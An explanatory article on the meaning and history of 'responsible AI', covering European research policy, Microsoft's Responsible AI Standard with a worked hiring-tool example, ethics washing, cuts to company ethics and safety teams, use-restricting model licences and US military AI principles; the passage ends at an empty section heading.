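# "Responsible AI": what the term means and how it relates to AI safety

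## What "responsible AI" means and where the term came from

Responsible AI (RAI) is an umbrella term for the principles, reviews and rules meant to make the building and use of artificial intelligence fair, accountable, transparent and reliable. Companies, governments, armies and universities all use the phrase, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Current definitions of responsible AI can differ widely. Stanford HAI's *What is Responsible AI?*, a glossary entry from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes frameworks and practices that guide the "ethical and safe" development of AI, with building users' trust as one aim. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which compares how countries govern AI, starts from human rights. Under its definition, AI must respect those rights, protect people from harm, promote inclusion and serve the public good, which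 requires national institutions and public participation as well as technical safeguards. A company could plausibly meet the Stanford definition with a good internal process, but it could not meet the Index's definition alone, because much of the work falls to governments, which both regulate AI and use it.

The phrase has at least five uses. In universities it names a research programme that draws on philosophy, law, social science and computing. In companies it usually means a management system with written principles, staff who review products and a procedure for hard cases. Civil services use it for codes that officials follow when they buy or run AI. Armed forces have made it a doctrine for military systems. Some developers release their models under "responsible AI licences", which forbid certain uses. *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025), a history written for the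 British research programme BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), adds that people also apply the term to a kind of product, as if software could itself be responsible. Much of the academic argument is about whether that use makes sense.

Responsible AI is related to AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics is research and advocacy on the moral and social effects of AI, with a focus on present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a system.

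The scope of "AI safety" has changed more than once. Researchers who feared human extinction took up the phrase around 2015, partly because it also covered respectable engineering problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, used the example of a cleaning robot to explain its problems. Later, many people went back to using the term for catastrophic risk alone, while others kept the broad sense. Tollon and Vallor write "Safety" for existential risk and "safety" for harms such as bias, lost work and concentrated power. The line between AI ethics and AI safety was also unclear in 2012, when the conference they count as the first on the ethics of AI was about artificial general intelligence.

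### From European science policy to Dignum

The "responsible" in responsible AI has an ancestor in "responsible research and innovation" (RRI), an idea from European research policy. EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, dates RRI's beginnings to the period after French, Dutch and Irish voters rejected European treaties in referendums in 2005 and 2008, when there were steady calls to give citizens a greater role in EU decisions. In May 2011, officials from the European Commission's research directorate met with academics, funders and consultants to discuss a policy for RRI.

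One of the organisers, von Schomberg, then set out the idea at length in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013). He defined RRI as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and the rest of society become "mutually responsive to each other", with attention to whether an innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Von Schomberg argues that in a modern economy the state checks products for safety, quality and efficacy before sale, and the market decides whether anybody wants them, but no one is responsible for asking whether a technology benefits society. When a technology does damage, one person is seldom to blame, because many people contributed to it and few of them foresaw the result. He concludes that responsibility is collective and that society has to exercise it early, while designs can still change.

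The chapter illustrates this with examples of failure. The Dutch government spent 300 million euros over fifteen years on an electronic patient record system. It did not address who owned the data or who was responsible for mistakes until late in the project, which it abandoned in 2011 after the senate rejected it over privacy. When Monsanto brought genetically modified soya to the European market in the mid-1990s, environmental groups rejected it outright, which also hurt the rest of the industry. Von Schomberg proposes judging what is desirable by the aims in the Treaty on European Union, such as social justice, equality and protection of the environment, because Europeans agreed on them democratically. The treaty also lists competitiveness and growth, so somebody still has to weigh one aim against another.

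Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, also in 2013, gave the approach its best-known form, which has four dimensions. Anticipation means thinking through possible effects in advance. Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own assumptions and motives, and inclusion means that they involve people outside the laboratory. Responsiveness means that they can change course based on what they learn from the other three. It is perhaps the hardest of the four, since a project can consult widely and then carry on as before.

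Tollon and Vallor think RRI moved responsibility from the makers of a technology to the properties of the product. The passage they quote from von Schomberg does not quite support this. It describes how markets already treat innovations, and von Schomberg argues later in the chapter that RRI calls that arrangement into question. He does want products to meet standards, but his remedy is mostly a process among people.

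Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist then at Delft University of Technology, proposed three design principles for AI in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2017): accountability, responsibility and transparency. Accountability means that a system can explain and justify its decisions to its users and others it interacts with. Responsibility covers the role of people and the chain that links a system's decision to the data and people that shaped it. Transparency means that outsiders can inspect and reproduce how the system decides, and can see how its makers govern the data.

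At that time, Dignum also thought that machines should be able to reason about human values and act on them, and that no system could be truly intelligent without understanding responsibility. Five years later, the emphasis had shifted to people. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2022), the written version of a keynote, argues that responsible AI demands more responsibility from the people behind a system, rather than transferring it to the machine. They answer for what the system does and for the decision to use AI in that setting at all. Dignum compares an algorithm to a recipe for apple pie, which can't make a pie by itself, since the result depends as much on the baker and the ingredients. If a bank's software turns down a loan, then, the bank can't just answer that "the algorithm decided". It has to say who chose the data, who approved the system and why it uses software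 for loans.

The change is one of emphasis, since the later paper still says AI systems should take account of values and explain their reasoning. But it determines who is to blame, and Dignum has kept that position. *The AI Paradox* (2026), a post introducing Dignum's book of the same name, again describes AI as something that people create, deploy and govern.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises doubt about whether this view holds for software that acts for long periods on its own. If autonomous agents spread through the economy, a great deal of activity could have no responsible entity behind it, and a search for the human or corporate owner of a harmful agent "may prove futile". This is a problem for the 2022 paper's claim that AI systems are fully under the control of their owners or users. It is less of a problem for the claim about who ought to answer for those systems,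 because the difficulty of tracing owners is a reason to make people register and answer for agents before releasing them. An agent that nobody owns, or that has outlived its owner, would be a harder case, and Dignum's account needs some addition to cover it.

Responsibility can also be assigned to the wrong people. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of the language in research on generative AI in higher education, found that "responsible AI" could refer to safe model design, lawful procurement, ethics teaching or honest use by students. The phrase "responsibly using" generative AI assigns duties to users and leaves out the companies that supply it. About a fifth of the obligations in that literature were not assigned to anyone in particular.

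### How companies took up the word

Tollon and Vallor date the label to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms began using it for work on making their products fairer, safer and more private. Dignum's first paper appeared that September, so academic and commercial use began at about the same time, and the term is not simply a corporate invention.

Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft joined the Partnership on AI, a body set up in 2016 to work out good practice. Google and Microsoft had published AI principles by 2018, and Facebook, now Meta, set up a responsible AI team in 2019. Historians later applied the label "responsible AI" to some of this material. Tollon and Vallor's timeline lists OpenAI among the companies that released responsible AI guidelines in 2018, but the OpenAI Charter of that year reads more like a document about AI safety. Its headings are broadly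 distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation.

Companies chose "responsible AI" although they almost certainly knew the older phrase "AI ethics". The number of papers with both AI and ethics in their titles rose from 10 in 2015 to 342 in 2020. Tollon and Vallor suggest that companies may have preferred "responsible" because "ethics" raises open questions about justice and the good life, which a business may not want to ask. "Responsible" already sounds good, and a technical team can take it to mean following the right process with the right tools, such as checklists, impact assessments and fairness tests. This explanation rests mainly on the connotations of the two words, but it fits what the companies went on to build.

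### How far the definitions agree

The most systematic check on the academic meaning is *Unravelling Responsible AI*, an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews) by Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues (2025). They searched four research databases for peer-reviewed reviews in English that dealt with responsibility and AI and were published between 2013 and May 2024. They chose 2013 because the EU adopted RRI frameworks that year. After removing duplicates, they had 555 papers, of which they excluded 406 based on titles and abstracts and another 124 after partial reading. They read the remaining 25 in full and kept 12, excluding some of the others because their methods weren't described in enough detail to repeat.

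Twelve reviews were left, and five of those never defined responsible AI or said what they meant by responsibility, though all twelve assumed that readers would know. Several treated the term as a synonym for "ethical" or "trustworthy" AI, or as a part of one of them. "Responsible" itself carried five meanings:

- accountability when something goes wrong
- an organisation's commitment to society
- a set of principles and practices
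- sensible use by the public, and education for it
- the motives that lead people to follow the principles

Twelve reviews are too few, and too odd a mix, to measure how vague the term is. One is about dentistry and another about playful ways to teach AI to children, and it would not be surprising if papers like these skipped the definitions. The search terms also excluded work that uses the term "machine learning" but never "AI". Still, the vagueness looks real, because the result agrees with an earlier, larger count cited by Reyes-Cruz and colleagues. In that count, Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen found that only 5 of 254 papers specifically addressed the definition.

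Reyes-Cruz and colleagues recommend that writers state which meaning of "responsible AI" they intend, rather than proposing a single definition. They suggest "AI made responsibly" as a clearer phrase because it doesn't describe the machine itself as responsible. Dignum reached a similar position in 2022.

### What civilian governments mean by it

Governments mostly use "responsible AI" to cover duties for their own departments and advice for everyone else. The difference between duties and advice matters more than the wording of the principles, which vary little between countries.

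In Britain, responsible AI consists mainly of research funding and guidance. BRAID grew out of a 2022 funding call and has £15.9 million to spend up to 2028. The government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles, including fairness, transparency and a route for contesting decisions. Existing regulators were to apply these principles using the powers they already had, and the paper created no new legal duty. Government policy, rather than statute, requires central departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools they use.

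Singapore's 2019 *Model AI Governance Framework* is voluntary. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that began work in 2020, also issued only non-binding reports and recommendations, written by its experts. Dignum belonged to its working group on responsible AI, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography *Virginia Dignum*. In 2024 the partnership joined forces with the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies.

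Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* took effect in September 2024, and a second version replaced it in December 2025. The policy requires most federal agencies to name officials accountable for their use of AI and to publish a statement about that use. It imposes no duties on private firms.

Canada has the most developed scheme of the group. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019 and revised it in June 2025, giving existing systems until June 2026 to comply. Before a department uses software to make or support a decision about people, it fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which covers topics such as the people affected, the data, and how easily officials could reverse a mistake. The answers produce a score, expressed as a percentage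 of the maximum, and each quarter of the scale corresponds to an impact level. The levels range from I, for little or no impact that is easy to undo, to IV, for very high impact that may be irreversible.

The directive imposes more duties at higher levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Under the directive as first issued, anyone refused a benefit at Level III or IV received an explanation with the decision, while anyone refused at Level II had to request one. A Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board itself.

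The questionnaire also awards points for precautions, and a department that earns at least 80% of them has 15% taken off the system's impact score. A system that scores 55% would drop from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer be required to have a person decide. One can defend this as a reward for careful work, but it also means that a department can drop the human decision-maker based on its own answers about its precautions.

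The directive is an instruction from central government, so it binds federal departments but not companies that use similar software on their own customers. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have covered some of those companies, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

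## Company rules and teams, and the charge of ethics washing

Canada's directive applies only to government, and for most of the past decade the companies that build AI have written their own rules. The best argument for those rules is that a principle changes little until somebody turns it into an engineering requirement, with a test and a reviewer. Microsoft had a principle of fairness by 2018, but no rule required its engineers to measure error rates group by group. In March 2020, an outside academic study found that speech-to-text systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft (2022) admitted that its testing before release had not covered enough of the ways people speak.

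### How Microsoft turned principles into requirements

In 2016 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the director of its research arm, Eric Horvitz, founded the Aether Committee to advise the company on AI. The name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website, a working group proposed three tests in 2017 for spotting products that need special review, and they have hardly changed since. A product counts as a Sensitive Use if there is a significant probability that its use or misuse will do one of the following:

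- injure someone physically or psychologically
- damage someone's legal position or life opportunities
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights

In 2019 Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, which took over these reviews and wrote the company's Responsible AI Standard with Aether's experts. The first version, also from 2019, was internal. Microsoft (2022) published the second, which sets 17 goals under six principles: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. Most goals have numbered requirements. Three goals, on privacy, security and accessibility, only require teams to follow other company policies.

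### A hiring tool under the 2022 Standard

Before a Microsoft team can develop software that reads job applications and recommends people for interview, it has to complete an impact assessment and get named reviewers to approve it. In its guide to the assessment, Microsoft (2022) tells teams to list every use they can think of, however outlandish, and to sort the list into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuses. The guide's example is software that predicts how long hospital patients will stay. Allocating beds is an intended use, an insurer's refusal to pay for longer stays is an unsupported use, and hacking the system to change nurses' shifts is a misuse.

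The hiring tool's intended use would be ranking applicants for a recruiter. A manager might also use the scores to choose whom to make redundant, a use the team never tested, and an applicant might hide text in a CV to trick the software. The team checks all of these against the Sensitive Use tests. Access to employment is one of the life opportunities listed in the tests, so the team reports the tool to the Office of Responsible AI, which can add requirements.

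The team also has to write down how well the tool's output represents what it is supposed to measure. If the tool learned from past hiring decisions, its score predicts whom recruiters used to like, which may differ from who would do the job well.

Next come the release criteria, the targets a product should meet before release. For quality of service, the team sets a maximum gap in performance between groups and, if it wants one, a minimum for every group. For tools that affect who gets jobs, loans and the like, it also sets a maximum gap in the rates at which groups receive them. The Standard requires the team to consider combinations of characteristics as well as single ones, but it leaves the numbers to the team. Say the team chooses these:

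- the tool agrees with experienced recruiters about at least 85% of applicants in every group
- agreement differs between groups by no more than 5 percentage points
- the share of applicants recommended for interview differs by no more than 5 points

It then runs the tool on 4,000 old applications, 1,000 from each of four groups, with these invented results:

| Group | Tool agrees with recruiters | Tool recommends interview |
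|---|---|---|
| Men under 50 | 90% | 30% |
| Women under 50 | 91% | 29% |
| Men 50 and over | 91% | 28% |
| Women 50 and over | 83% | 21% |

The tool misses all three criteria because of the last group. If the team had compared only men with women, or only younger with older applicants, the tool would have passed. For women as a whole, agreement is 87% and the interview rate is 25%, compared with 90.5% and 29% for men. Both gaps are within the limits.

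If a tool misses its target, Microsoft requires the team to reconsider the training data, features, objective and algorithm, and to take legal advice on the trade-offs. For example, the team might find that the tool marks people down for career breaks, and retraining might close half the gap. The team would then document any "justifiable factors" that explain the remaining gap and tell customers about it.

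The fairness goals don't forbid release at that point, so a refusal has to come from somewhere else. Teams must escalate unresolved issues to the Office of Responsible AI. If a Sensitive Use requires stricter quality control than the tool's ordinary uses and the tool can't meet the criteria, the Office decides what happens. If evidence shows that the tool doesn't work at all for a given use, the team must either stop promoting that use and warn customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the tool.

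The Standard's strictness therefore depends heavily on the targets the team picks and on what the Office decides. A team that had chosen a minimum of 80% and maximum gaps of 10 points would have passed the same tool unchanged. The named reviewers may object to targets that loose, but the Standard contains no figure they can cite.

### Did the rules change any products?

According to Horvitz's page, the reviews led Microsoft to decline some customer deals and limit others, though the page doesn't name or count them. Microsoft attributes two product decisions to its responsible AI programme. It restricted access to Custom Neural Voice, which can produce a near-copy of a person's voice, and added technical checks that the speaker had taken part. In 2022 it began to retire the features of its face-analysis service that guessed people's emotions, gender and age, partly because scientists don't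 agree on what an emotion is or how to read one from a face.

Customers who wanted the remaining facial recognition services now needed approval. Uber, an existing customer, used the technology to check that drivers matched their accounts (Fortune, 2022). Annette Zimmermann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, gave VentureBeat a less flattering explanation for the changes. She said Microsoft stopped selling the emotion and demographic features because it might have no control over how customers used them. The two explanations are compatible, since Sensitive Use reviews check for uncontrolled misuse, among other things.

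### The 2026 redesign and its figures

The 2022 Standard treats a product as a single system with a list of uses. By 2026 one product might combine several models, some of them from other companies, with outside tools and a memory of earlier conversations. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a rebuilt Standard with two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers the models, platform services and applications that Microsoft builds, including those it builds for a single customer. The new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses. It would apply if Microsoft bought the hiring tool from a supplier for its own recruiters.

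The requirements also come in two types. Core requirements apply to every model, platform service or application, and the first is to "know" the technology by working out which features or uses need extra checks. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as emotionally sensitive conversations, frontier models (where they match the company's separate frontier framework) and agents, which are software that carries out a task in several steps on its own. The hiring tool would begin with the core requirements for an application. If a later version emailed candidates and booked interviews by itself, the agent requirements would apply too. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a summary for the public, presents this structure as a way to update rules as capabilities and risks change, though the same structure would also make rules easier to relax.

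From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The Sensitive Uses team has processed just over 1,900 cases since 2019, almost a quarter of them in that year. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers.

Those figures sort the cases by type, so readers can't tell from them how many products the reviewers refused, delayed or sent back for changes, or how often a team missed a criterion and released the product anyway. Some reviews may also involve much less work than others. Nearly 2,500 a year is about ten every working day, and Microsoft explains that staff answer a few factual questions, after which its system directs them to the relevant requirements. Even a rough count of products changed would be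 more informative than the number reviewed. A low number of refusals wouldn't prove that the process is weak, because teams may drop bad ideas before submitting them.

Microsoft provides case studies of its own choosing instead of that count. Before releasing Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, the team made it ask for approval before sending or changing anything the user hadn't already authorised. The agent also refuses requests to evaluate individual employees' performance. In tests of an image generator, reviewers noticed that the model sometimes added children to pictures without being asked. The team tightened the filter and accepted that it would block some harmless images. These are real changes that limit the products somewhat, but we can't tell from a handful of successes how the other cases went.

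Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes launch reviews that differ by type of product. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves the release of models. Applications built on those models go through central expert risk reviews and other launch forums. An AGI Futures Council sits above these bodies and advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence. Its members are senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council makes recommendations but does not approve models. In 2025, one Google team completed over 350 exercises in which staff attacked the company's own products to find weaknesses. Like Microsoft's totals, that figure measures effort, not how often a launch was stopped.

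### Ethics washing

Ethics washing is the use of ethical language or bodies to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Ben Wagner, in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), argued that companies and governments were turning to ethics as a softer substitute for law. With no agreed list of ethical standards, a company can also shop around for the ones that suit it. Wagner didn't reject company ethics outright, and proposed six conditions for taking it seriously:

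- early and regular participation by outsiders
- independent external oversight
- openness about how and why decisions were made
- a stable set of standards, with reasons for choosing them
- no replacement of human rights by ethics
- a clear account of what happens when ethical commitments and the law conflict

Microsoft does fairly well on some of these. Its Sensitive Use tests have been stable and refer directly to human rights, and outside experts, including the British government's AI Security Institute, test some of its systems. It does worse on oversight and openness. The programme answers to a council led by Microsoft's president and chief technology officer, and then to a committee of its board. An outside body has certified the company's AI management system, but this kind of certificate doesn't cover decisions to release particular products. Google has tried an outside ethics council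 once, in 2019, and dissolved it little more than a week later after protests over its membership.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, made a broader accusation in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). Ochigame distinguished three possible kinds of regulation: voluntary principles with no binding law, moderate law that requires technical adjustments, and strict law that bans or restricts some uses. Ochigame argued that technology companies backed the first two and funded much of the academic work on AI ethics, which helped keep strict law off the agenda. On this view, even a sincere and well-run review process can help companies avoid strict law, because it makes a ban look unnecessary.

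This is difficult to test, since nobody knows what legislators would have done without the principles. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, which bans some uses and classes hiring software as high-risk, so voluntary ethics did not prevent binding law everywhere. The United States still had no comparable federal statute. Microsoft, in its introduction to the 2022 Standard, describes it as filling a gap in the law. A supporter can read that as a company acting before it had to, but Ochigame's readers will notice that Microsoft also got to choose the rules it would follow.

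In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agreed that companies use ethics as a shield, but objected to critics who then treat all ethics as public relations. Like the companies, these critics mistakenly reduce moral philosophy to boards, checklists and codes. Philosophy is also a way of asking whether a practice is justified at all, and the critics need it too, because calling a company's ethics fake relies on some idea of what real ethics would require. With the hiring tool, a company can use a checklist to confirm that the gap between groups is below 5 points. Deciding whether 5 points is acceptable, or whether software should rank people for jobs at all, takes moral reasoning.

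### The teams that companies cut

One of the critics' better pieces of evidence is what happened to the people companies employed to ask such questions. Google lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team within three months. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and Gebru said the company had fired her. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. Google kept the team, put its responsible AI work under a new head, and said it would double the number of researchers to 200.

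Twitter laid off all but one member of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company. The team had shown in 2021 that Twitter's automatic photo cropping slightly favoured white people and women, and Twitter had largely dropped the feature. Musk defended the company-wide layoffs by saying Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was separate from the Office of Responsible AI and worked directly with product designers. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 people in 2020, shrank to about seven in an October 2022 reorganisation, and was later eliminated in a round of 10,000 layoffs. At the time of the reorganisation, a Microsoft executive told the team that the company's top leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft responded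 that it had been adding responsible AI staff to its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI for six years. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, more than a third of them full-time.

In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which it had formed in 2019. Most of the staff moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

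Microsoft and Meta gave much the same reply, that the product groups now do this work. The reply has some merit, because the argument for having a Standard is that a requirement works best when the engineers who build the product carry it out. Microsoft's loss of seven people was also small by headcount. But product staff usually report to managers who want to launch, and an independent team can raise problems that no checklist covers. For example, Platformer reported that the Ethics and Society team had warned that an image generator could hurt the livelihoods of artists whose styles it copied, and had suggested blocking the names of living artists. Platformer reported that Microsoft didn't adopt the suggestion, while Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns.

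More recent changes have affected reviewers as well as ethics researchers. In 2025, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, according to the American broadcaster NPR, and later that year it cut jobs in its risk review organisation. In August 2026, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and closer to its lobbying and policy staff. Some inside Google feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. The article mentions no job cuts, but the move put the team further from the laboratory that approves the models. DIGITIMES calls it a "safety" team in the headline and a "responsibility" team in the text.

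### Teams under the "safety" name

Teams working on catastrophic risk haven't reliably lasted longer than these teams, though they might have if companies had made the cuts because they saw fairness and ethics as a luxury. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team lasted ten months, while Meta's Responsible AI team had lasted about four years. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024 after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research, and Microsoft and Meta had said much the same about their teams' work.

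OpenAI formed its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and gave its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it and says that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. In both accounts, the work is split among several people. They differ on whether a team still exists to combine the results, which matters if a model is moderately dangerous in several ways at once. A few weeks earlier, Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, had reported that one executive would take charge of both research and safety.

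These cases are too few to compare the two kinds of team properly, and surviving teams rarely make the news. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI has lasted since 2019, perhaps because it runs a procedure that products must go through. But the Preparedness team also had a formal role in releases, and it was still reorganised.

In October 2026, OpenAI also fired three safety researchers. They warned that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). OpenAI defended the decision by alleging a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Google had given a similar reason for firing Mitchell five years earlier.

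## Responsible AI as limits on use: pledges, licences and military rules

Microsoft's tests would catch a hiring tool that works badly for older women. Tests like these help less when a product works well but people object to how a customer wants to use it. Software that picks out people in aerial footage can help a rescue team find a lost hiker or an air force choose targets, and making it more accurate helps with both.

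Some people argue that responsibility lies mainly in how people use AI. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has made this argument against laws that regulate the models themselves. On this view, the responsible approach is to forbid unacceptable uses. This suits general-purpose models, because many people can agree on a few things a model shouldn't do even though nobody can list everything it might do. But the limits only work if whoever sets them can detect violations and has some power over the users responsible.

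### Google's list of forbidden uses

Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes Project Maven as a Pentagon initiative that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Google was a partner in it. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work and several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. That June it published its AI principles, which included four kinds of application it would not pursue:

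- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it)
- weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

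The list was narrower than many people remember. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The item on weapons depended on a technology's "principal purpose", so it might not have ruled out Maven, which analysed video. Google alone judged whether it had kept its word. Even so, an employee who found the company building a weapon could cite the specific commitment it had broken.

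Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that protects people and "supports national security". In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. It now goes ahead where it thinks the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and it applies that test case by case in its launch reviews.

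The change has some merit. A flat ban on weapons would also cover a system that shoots down drones aimed at a city, and few people at Google were thinking about such systems in 2018. But the reasons Hassabis and Manyika gave for working with democratic armies don't explain why Google also dropped its promise about surveillance that violates international norms, since a democracy presumably doesn't need such surveillance.

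### Licences that forbid uses

A pledge covers only the company that makes it. A developer that gives its model away has to bind strangers, and Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) try to do this. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues set out the idea in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022). The "open" versions, called OpenRAIL, let anyone use, change and redistribute a model free of charge, even commercially, as long as they respect a list of forbidden uses. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out under one in August 2022. Its main clauses work like this:

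- **Grant.** The user receives free copyright and patent licences to the model.
- **Forbidden uses.** An attachment rules out breaking the law, exploiting children, harassing people and giving medical advice, among other things. It also forbids fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, and predictions that a person will commit a crime.
- **Passing on.** Anyone who distributes the model, or a modified version, must put the same restrictions into their own terms as an enforceable provision and give recipients a copy of the licence.
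- **Output.** The licensor claims no rights in the pictures. The user answers for them and can't use them for a forbidden purpose either.
- **Updates.** The licensor reserves the right to restrict uses that violate the licence, remotely if necessary.

Suppose a company adapts the model to illustrate news stories and sells the result to a newspaper. The company can set its own price and other terms, but its contract has to forbid the same uses as the original licence. If the newspaper passes the model on to a partner, it has to forbid those uses too.

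By the end of 2023, roughly 40,000 software and model repositories had licences of this general type, according to McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024). Meta's Llama 2 is among them, with its own licence and a separate acceptable use policy. The total probably overstates how many developers chose such terms deliberately, because anyone who adapts a model like Stable Diffusion has to keep its restrictions on use.

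Many programmers object that these models are not open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, doesn't accept licences that exclude a field of activity, and its 2024 definition for AI requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. The dispute is partly about the label, but the licences also create practical problems. A developer who combines several models has to obey every model's list of restrictions. The terms can also be too broad, as with the ban on medical advice, which applies to careful clinics as well as quacks.

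Enforcement is the harder problem. A licensor can sue or end the licence only after it learns of the misuse, which is difficult when the model runs on the user's own computers. The right to restrict use remotely has little effect once somebody has the file offline. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects the numbers that make up a trained model. Also, a person harmed by a forbidden use is not a party to the licence.

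In 2024, researchers with links to the Chinese army described a military chatbot built on a Llama model, although Meta's policy forbade military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could do little about a model that anyone could download. Days later, it made an exception to the policy for American defence agencies and their contractors. The Chinese developer DeepSeek barred military use in the licence for its V3 model in December 2024, but a month later it released its next model, R1, under the MIT licence, which does not forbid any uses.

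### What the US military meant by "responsible"

An army can't promise never to cause injury, so it needs a different idea of responsible AI, one about judgement and control in the use of force. In February 2020 the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, adopted five principles on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how the department develops and uses AI.
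- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant people understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** engineers design systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate if they show unintended behaviour.

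The last principle, "governable", is the closest to AI safety's concern with loss of control. If software that marks missile launchers in drone footage begins marking farm machinery as well, the system should have some means of detecting the error, and its operators should be able to switch it off. This has to be part of the design, because a unit that relies on the software for its whole routine may have no practical way to carry on without it. But the principle doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A separate directive on autonomous weapons, which the department revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can vary from one weapon to another.

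In 2021 the department followed the principles with a memo on six "tenets": governance, users' trust in the systems, testing and monitoring over a product's life, the requirements the military writes before it buys, cooperation with allies and industry, and training. The *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* of June 2022 broke each tenet into tasks and assigned them to specific offices.

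In October 2026, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked on progress by surveying officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most projects had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The division that teaches the rest of the department about responsible AI was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of those posts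 by February 2026.

### "Any lawful use"

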